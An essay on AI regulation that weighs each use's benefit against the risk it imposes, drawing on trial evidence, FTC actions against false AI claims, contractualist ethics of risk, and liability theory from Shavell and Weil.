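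Beating the official forecast is a demanding test, because that forecast is the best alternative the public has. The center's forecasters now consult AI models themselves, so the official forecasts already include some of the AI's benefit, and the test does not purely compare AI with people. A single season also covers only a few storms, so one unusual storm can change the averages.

An extra day's warning of a storm saves lives only if officials order an evacuation and people can leave. A regulator that wanted to count the lives saved from a more accurate forecast would have to estimate those steps separately, and they are much less certain than the storm's path.

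### What is entertainment worth?

The main benefit of a talking toy or a novelty app is that people enjoy it, and no exam score or symptom scale measures that. Economists usually measure enjoyment by willingness to pay, the most someone would pay for a product. For a free product, they can ask how much money people would need to go without it. Both measures are better than revenue, which leaves out whatever people would have paid above the price. They are also based on people's own tastes, so no official has to decide whether a novelty app is frivolous.

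People who would pay to keep a product may still wish it didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for both themselves and others at their university to leave.

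| | Payment needed to leave alone | Payment offered for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

Based on average answers about quitting alone, 100 TikTok users would appear to get $5,900 of benefit from four weeks of the app, yet the same users would pay $2,800 to be rid of it if everyone else quit too. About 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. They used it largely because staying away while their friends were on it would have been worse.

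The results come from students and concern two social networks, so they don't transfer directly to AI. Someone who chats alone with a fictional character loses little if others stop, so individual demand may be a fair measure of that product's benefit. The trap is more likely with AI that writes essays or polishes dating profiles, which people may use mainly because their rivals do. A regulator could ask Bursztyn's second question about such products before counting their popularity as a benefit.

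People can also misjudge what a product does for them. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier, and after the payments ended they used Facebook less than people who had stayed. Willingness to pay is an especially doubtful measure of benefit for AI companions, whose users may be dependent on them, and for children's toys, because the parent pays and the child bears the risk. It also rises with income, so a toy for rich families would seem more beneficial than an equally loved toy for poor families.

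### When a use passes only on average

Any estimate of benefit has a range, and a regulator has to decide which part of it to use. Suppose an AI system warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a trial, 100 of the 10,000 patients without the system die of sepsis, compared with 70 of the 10,000 with it. The best estimate is that the system prevents 30 deaths per 10,000 patients. Chance could have shifted that estimate by about 26 in either direction, so the plausible range is 4 to 56.

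Suppose also that its false alarms lead to needless treatment, which is known to kill 10 patients in every 10,000, and that the regulator requires the benefit to exceed the harm.

| Estimate of benefit | Deaths prevented per 10,000 | Deaths caused per 10,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30 | 10 | Pass |
| Cautious end of the range | 4 | 10 | Fail |
| Cautious end, after a trial four times as large with the same average | 17 | 10 | Pass |

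Gaps this wide are common. In the Sierra Leone trial, the low end of the range was 0.03 standard deviations, about a tenth of the average.

There is a good case for using the average, because if it is right, the system saves a net 20 lives per 10,000 patients, and a hospital that waits for more evidence will lose those lives. But the average can be trusted only if it comes from a fair sample of the evidence. It will be inflated if a company runs five trials and submits only the best one, or if a regulator sees only products with promising results.

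The cautious end of the range is therefore the better basis for granting a looser limit when the company supplies the evidence and other people bear the harm. Using it also gives the company a reason to run a larger trial, which would narrow the range. If an independent body has already collected all the evidence and the regulator can easily reverse its decision, the average is usually good enough. A regulator that used the cautious end of every estimate, for harms as well as benefits, would reject many products that save lives.

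### Provisional approval

The sepsis system might save many lives before a larger trial could finish. Provisional approval would let some hospitals use it in the meantime, on condition that the company collects the missing evidence.

In January 2025, NICE recommended four AI tools for use in the health service while researchers gather more evidence. The tools help doctors spot broken bones on X-rays. Since 1992, the FDA has given accelerated approval to drugs when early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, suggest that patients will benefit. The company must confirm the benefit in a later trial.

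The later review can take far too long. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the follow-up trial found no benefit, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. A company already selling its product has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

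For AI, an approval that expired on a fixed date would be safer than one that lasted until a regulator acted, because delay would then hurt the company rather than the public. A cap on the number of users would limit the damage if the benefit turned out not to exist. The regulator could also require the company to release the system to hospitals in random order, so that those with later start dates served as the comparison group. This design, which Li and colleagues used with university classes, avoids METR's problem of finding people willing to give up a tool they already have.

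Unlike a drug, software can change during a trial and soon after it. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, so the result reflects a mix of two models, and newer models have since overtaken both. Repeating a full trial for every update would be impractical. A regulator could instead accept a quick test showing that the new version does at least as well on the same tasks, and ask for a new trial only after a major change in how people use the product.

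### Action against false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about what their AI does. It has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. For health claims, that usually means competent and reliable scientific evidence.

In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. Workado agreed to keep evidence for any future claims.

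The FTC's approach works against specific, checkable claims, but usually only after customers have relied on them. It works much less well against a company that calls its chatbot caring, or that lets users' testimonials imply a benefit it never states. The penalties can also be small compared with the sales that a false claim brings in. If a regulator had granted a looser risk limit because of a claimed benefit, it could withdraw that limit as soon as the claim failed. A company whose product depended on the limit would have more to fear from losing it than from a fine the size of DoNotPay's.

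## Who may decide what a use is worth, and is it fair to those at risk?

Adults can usually decide what a product is worth when they alone bear its risk. When other people bear it, someone with public authority has to decide how much danger the users' benefit can justify, and measuring that benefit accurately doesn't settle the question. Suppose a flawless trial showed that each year a novelty app gives its users £10m of enjoyment and kills five strangers. HSE's 2001 figure of about £1m for each death avoided would value the enjoyment at about twice as much as the five lives, but the strangers' families could still ask why their relatives had to die for other people's entertainment.

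### Who decides, who benefits and who is at risk

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sorts people into three roles: those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. One person can have several roles, and the combination varies between AI products.

| Example | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
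| An adult confides in a companion app | The user | The user | The user |
| Someone clones voices for prank calls | The user | The user | The people called |
| A company trains a model that could help start a pandemic | The company | Its customers and investors, perhaps many others | Everyone |

If an adult knows the risks of a companion app and can stop using it, other people have little standing to say that the comfort it gives isn't worth it. Both conditions matter, because a patient whose only hospital uses AI to read scans can't easily refuse it, and a company can't claim that users accepted a danger it never disclosed.

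A user also can't consent for the people they endanger. *Democratising AI* points out that a drug discovery tool would greatly benefit fairly few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, while others could use it to find toxins.

In *Ethical Risk for AI*, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply Hansson's roles to AI and add the idea of domination from political theory. They look for cases in which one party's decision about an AI system harms people who had no say in it. The voice cloner's victims, most of the people at risk from a pandemic, and a small child whose parents buy a talking toy all fit this description.

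### Can many small pleasures outweigh a death?

A utilitarian would add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the highest total. On this view, an app that gives three million people 50p of amusement each does £1.5m of good, which outweighs one death at HSE's figure. The same calculation would justify a scan reader that killed one patient and saved two, and the utilitarian sees no difference in kind between the two cases.

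The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues against this kind of addition with an example quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). During a World Cup match, equipment falls on a man in a television station's transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, and his injury won't get worse if they wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to an hour of agony. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

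Scanlon's contractualism requires that an action be justifiable to each person separately. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) supports this approach with a remark by C. S. Lewis about two people with toothache in the same room. Nobody suffers double the pain, so there is no combined pain to weigh against anything else.

But the victim in the transmitter example is known and already suffering. Television also causes deaths among people nobody can identify in advance, because engineers climb masts and a few will eventually fall. If viewers' enjoyment could never justify a death, it would be wrong to run a television station, and much the same is true of cars, swimming pools and toys. A contractualist therefore needs some way to permit ordinary risks without going back to adding up small pleasures.

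Scanlon has become less confident in his own theory. In his 2025 paper *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, he wrote that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability to others may well have been a mistake.

### Judging each person's prospects

In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick proposes judging a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, a view called ex ante contractualism. Rüger explains it with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one leg permanently paralysed. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

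Frick chooses the second vaccine. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, it gives each child an expected 9.99, while the first gives 8. Every parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second. Someone who looked only at the outcome would choose the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg. Scanlon originally judged policies by their outcomes, but later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

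Software that reads scans passes Frick's test if it misses fewer tumours than doctors do. Each patient then has better prospects with it, including the few whose tumours only the software will miss.

An AI toy could pass the same test. If serious harm counts as heavily as a death, a one-in-100,000 yearly risk of it amounts to a loss of about £10 a year for each child. The toy passes if it gives the child over £10 a year more enjoyment than an ordinary toy would. On Frick's view, medicine therefore doesn't rank above play, as long as the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit.

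Contractualists who compare individual complaints instead of adding up harms reach a strange result when users endanger other people. Suppose a million people each get £10 of fun a year from a voice-cloning app, and scams that use it give each of a billion other people a one-in-10-million yearly risk of death. Avoiding that risk is worth 10p a year to each of them, while a ban would cost each user £10. The users have the strongest individual complaint, so these contractualists would allow the app. Yet the scams would kill about 100 people a year, a loss valued at £100m, while the users get £10m of fun. A utilitarian would ban the app. Comparing complaints one by one can thus protect a frivolous use, unless contractualists give extra weight to the complaints of people on whom others impose a risk.

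Frick accepts that his theory needs a limit. In another of his examples, a mining company can rescue one trapped miner or spend the same money on reducing the risk of death for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. He would rescue the trapped man, who faces certain death and so has the strongest claim. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick agrees that if the number is large enough, the company should let the man die. In that case he would add a separate principle that counts the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory that needs other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer isn't worth much on its own.

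*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis.

### Victims nobody has identified

Rüger's main objection concerns people who are certain to be harmed but whom nobody can identify. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the one box with weak glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where strong glass will stop the bullets but the hostages will be slightly disfigured. If you don't choose, he will kill them all.

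If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist would say to save her, because her death is far worse than any one disfigurement. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak box. If a disfigured life counts as 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should now let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger thinks that hiding who is in the weak box can't make this right.

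The same problem can arise in medical AI. Suppose software that reads scans always misses tumours in the about one in 1,000 people who have a rare lung shape. As long as nobody knows who they are, every patient's prospects look good. Once the hospital identifies them, they have an overwhelming objection to relying on the software. A company could therefore make its product look fairer by never checking which patients it fails.

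Frick offers a partial answer. He would excuse ignorance only where finding out would take more effort or money than people can reasonably expect. A company that could cheaply test its software on different body types or skin colours would have no excuse for not doing so. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes instead that a person's complaint be reduced according to the objective risk rather than the risk as it appears to someone with limited information. But a regulator can act only on what it knows or can find out, so in practice both proposals lead to a duty to test.

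### A fair system of risks

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, then asks when other considerations may override it. Requiring everyone's actual consent would let any resident stop all the traffic in a town. Hansson considers several other rules and finds a problem with all but the last.

If a risk only has to be smaller than the total benefit, a factory may endanger its neighbours for the profit of people who live elsewhere. If each person has to gain more than they risk from every activity, almost nothing is allowed, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive to work. People can still gain overall by exchanging risks. For example, someone may live near a factory whose product they never use, and buy from another factory that endangers somebody else.

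Hansson asks whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to the exposed person's advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable. Otherwise, a society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class, as long as people in that class were slightly better off than they would be outside society.

A scan reader fits Hansson's rule well if the patients it endangers also have access to it. A talking toy fits if its buyers' children are the only ones at risk. A voice cloner for prank calls is harder to judge. An old man who never uses AI may gain more from better storm forecasts than he loses to scam calls, so the cloner's maker could argue that AI as a whole works to his advantage. But he would be even better off with the forecasts and without the scams. A fair share of the advantages ought to include not having to put up with risks that contribute almost nothing to the system, although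 Hansson doesn't say this explicitly and calls his rule preliminary.

The fairness condition matters more between countries. If people in rich countries got most of the useful AI while hospitals in poor ones suffered more cyberattacks, a large net benefit worldwide wouldn't make the arrangement fair.

### Should the state rank medicine above play?

Many liberal philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin, have argued that the state should stay neutral between ideas of a good life. Some people value a long life above all, and others would accept a shorter one with more games, jokes and company. An official who gives a diagnostic tool a looser risk limit than a companion app seems to impose the first group's values on both. Kenneth Carr made a practical version of this objection when he argued against letting the NRC judge benefits.

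One reply is that regulators already rank uses, as the NRC does with smoke detectors and luminous gadgets. That shows such rankings are workable, but not that they are right.

A better reply depends on who bears the risk. Most people accept an ambulance siren at three in the morning but not a neighbour's party music at the same volume. A council that bans the music is deciding how much lost sleep one person's pleasure can justify for the rest of the street, without calling the music worthless. A single noise limit for both wouldn't be neutral either, because the neighbours would lose sleep or ambulances.

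So the neutrality objection is strong when adults risk only their own safety and weak when they endanger other people. It also counts against fine distinctions between the worth of different uses. Nearly everyone needs health whatever else they want from life, which gives the state a reason to favour medicine without judging anyone's tastes. But most people need company too, so a regulator that treated a lonely adult's companion app as no more valuable than a novelty ringtone would be making the kind of judgement that liberals object to.

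### Choices made for children

A young child can't consent to the risks of a talking toy. The child bears those risks, but some of the benefit goes to the parent, who may have bought the toy partly to get half an hour of peace.

A suitable test, based on Frick's argument, is whether a guardian who cared only about this child would accept the risk. The guardian would count the child's enjoyment and learning, but not the parent's free time or the company's profit. Many guardians would accept a climbing frame, because children gain a lot from climbing and most injuries heal. They would also accept a scan reader that made a missed tumour less likely. They would find it harder to accept a toy that might make a child emotionally dependent, partly because nobody has measured the danger and partly because the child's attachment to the toy can't count as evidence that it does good.

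A stricter limit for toys can be justified entirely by the fact that someone other than the child makes the choice, even if play is considered valuable. The same reasoning would apply to educational apps and children's health apps, though a larger proven benefit to the child could justify more risk.

### Who can authorise a catastrophic risk?

Nobody can opt out of a risk to everyone. If each person had a veto, one person could stop any dangerous model, and another who hoped it would lead to a cure could veto that decision. Some people conclude that only a public process can give permission to impose such a risk.

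*The Right to AI* (2025) bases this conclusion on the idea from democratic theory that people should have a part in making decisions that affect them. An opinion article in Stuff (2026) calls for an independent regulator that could refuse an AI system, as other regulators can refuse a drug or a reactor, and that would enforce moral standards set by ordinary people. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* goes further and calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

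At present, the people most at risk from AI are mostly not the people in charge. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that risk thresholds for AI systems are being set by AI technologists rather than through democratic deliberation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and considered developers and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for addressing them.

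A company may estimate a risk more accurately than the public can, because it has better technical knowledge. But whether a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster is worth faster drug discovery isn't a technical question, and the company would earn money if the answer were yes. A public body can ask experts for the estimate and still make the decision itself.

Public permission has limits too, since American voters can't consent on behalf of Indonesians and nobody can ask future generations. A majority can also vote to impose a risk on a minority that gets none of the benefit, so Hansson's fairness condition still applies after a vote. Unlike a company's internal approval, a vote means that people with a claim to decide have made the decision, but the risk they accept may still be reckless.

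### Letting a price decide

Economists have an alternative that seems to avoid ranking uses. Each company would have to pay for all the harm it causes, either through the courts afterwards or through a tax equal to the expected harm. It would then go ahead with a product only if customers valued it enough to cover that cost.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, sets out the basic model. Let b be the benefit of an activity, x the cost of taking care, p the chance of an accident and L the loss it would cause. The activity is worthwhile only if

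b > x + p × L.

For the talking toy, p × L is £10 a year for each child. A maker that had to pay this as a tax would raise the toy's price, and families who valued the toy enough would still buy it. The regulator would have to estimate the harm to set the tax, but it could leave buyers to judge the benefit.

This requires strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under the ordinary negligence rule, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to ask whether the product is worth them.

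But strict liability can penalise a safer product if it applies only to AI. Suppose the software misses five tumours where doctors would have missed eight, and each missed tumour leads to a death valued at £1m. The software's maker would owe £5m, but the doctors would have owed nothing if they had been careful. The hospital would then have a financial reason to keep using doctors, even though they miss more tumours. The price favours the safer option only if doctors must also pay for the mistakes they make despite taking care, or if the maker gets some credit for the three lives the software saved.

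Pricing also gives the utilitarian's answer and has the same weakness. A rich enough user could pay for the right to endanger strangers, or to buy a fake nude of someone who refused to pose. Compensation helps when it can make up for the victim's loss, but money paid to a dead person's family doesn't compensate the person who died. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't even explain why victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If the risk was acceptable to each person beforehand, it is hard to say on that view what the people who are harmed are owed.

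### When the company can't pay

Shavell's main point is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up has £100m in assets and its model has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing £10bn of damage. The expected harm is £100m a year, but the start-up can expect to pay at most £1m a year. So it will launch a product that earns £5m a year, even though the product would have to be worth more than £100m a year to justify the risk.

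The company will also spend too little on safety. If a £10m precaution halved the chance of the accident, it would prevent £50m of expected harm but save the company only £0.5m.

Shavell considers several remedies, and none of them is complete.

- Compulsory insurance makes the company pay a premium equal to the expected harm, so it should launch only worthwhile products. But if the insurer can't tell how careful the company is, the company may take less care than it would with its own money at stake.
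- Minimum assets guarantee that the company can pay. They also exclude small companies that could have covered the expected losses, as Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also warns. A start-up with a good scan reader might have to close while a rich company went on selling novelty apps.
- Safety regulation forces the company to take particular precautions, but it doesn't make the company pay for the harm that remains. Too many companies may therefore take up the activity, however careful each of them is.

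A use-dependent limit could fill the last of these gaps, because it would stop uses whose benefits were too small to justify the remaining harm.

### When nobody can trace or repair the harm

Liability also weakens when nobody can identify who caused the harm, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. Hansson's 2004 paper gives an example of how easily this happens. Three chemicals each give cancer to five in every 1,000 people exposed, but the cancers differ in how common they already are.

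| Chemical | Cases per 1,000 without exposure | Cases per 1,000 with exposure | What investigators can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost 0 | 5 | The victims |
| B | 10 | 15 | The increase, but not the victims |
| C | 100 | 105 | Neither |

A court could order the maker of chemical A to pay. With chemical B, there is only a one-in-three chance that the chemical caused any given patient's illness, so no patient could prove that it probably did. A tax could still cover chemical B, because statisticians can measure the increase in illness. For chemical C, a study of 1,000 people would not give a court or a tax authority usable evidence. If companion apps make depression slightly more common, the harm will be more like that of B or C than that of A.

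Some harm is also beyond repair. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. If this rule covered every possible death, it would forbid driving. The rule is more convincing for disasters that would overwhelm hospitals, insurers and governments at once. No court could award damages after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from risking it.

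### Weil's proposals for AI liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would make companies pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, through extra damages in smaller cases. In a summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says that current US law falls short because it requires provable negligence and severely limits punitive damages.

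Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a £1 trillion disaster that nobody could pay for, so the expected harm is £10m a year. It also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same kind of danger. If a court added £1bn in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company would expect to pay a hundredth of that, or £10m a year, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

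Weil's other proposals deal with some of the problems above. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law already makes people pay for harm even when they take reasonable precautions. He would also require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The amount of cover would then depend on what the model could do, not on what its customers used it for.

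A company might respond by preventing the smaller accidents and ignoring the risk of disaster. If it cut the chance of a smaller accident to 1 in 1,000, it would expect to pay only £1m a year, while the chance of disaster stayed the same. Weil acknowledges this problem, and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That gives companies a better incentive, but a court would have to work out which precautions reduce both risks.

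Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see them mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers create risks for other people. He is right about the problem, and his scheme would spare officials from ranking uses. But it depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on a court's estimate of a disaster that has never occurred. If that estimate were ten times too low, the company would pay a tenth of what it should, and uses that weren't worth the risk would go ahead.
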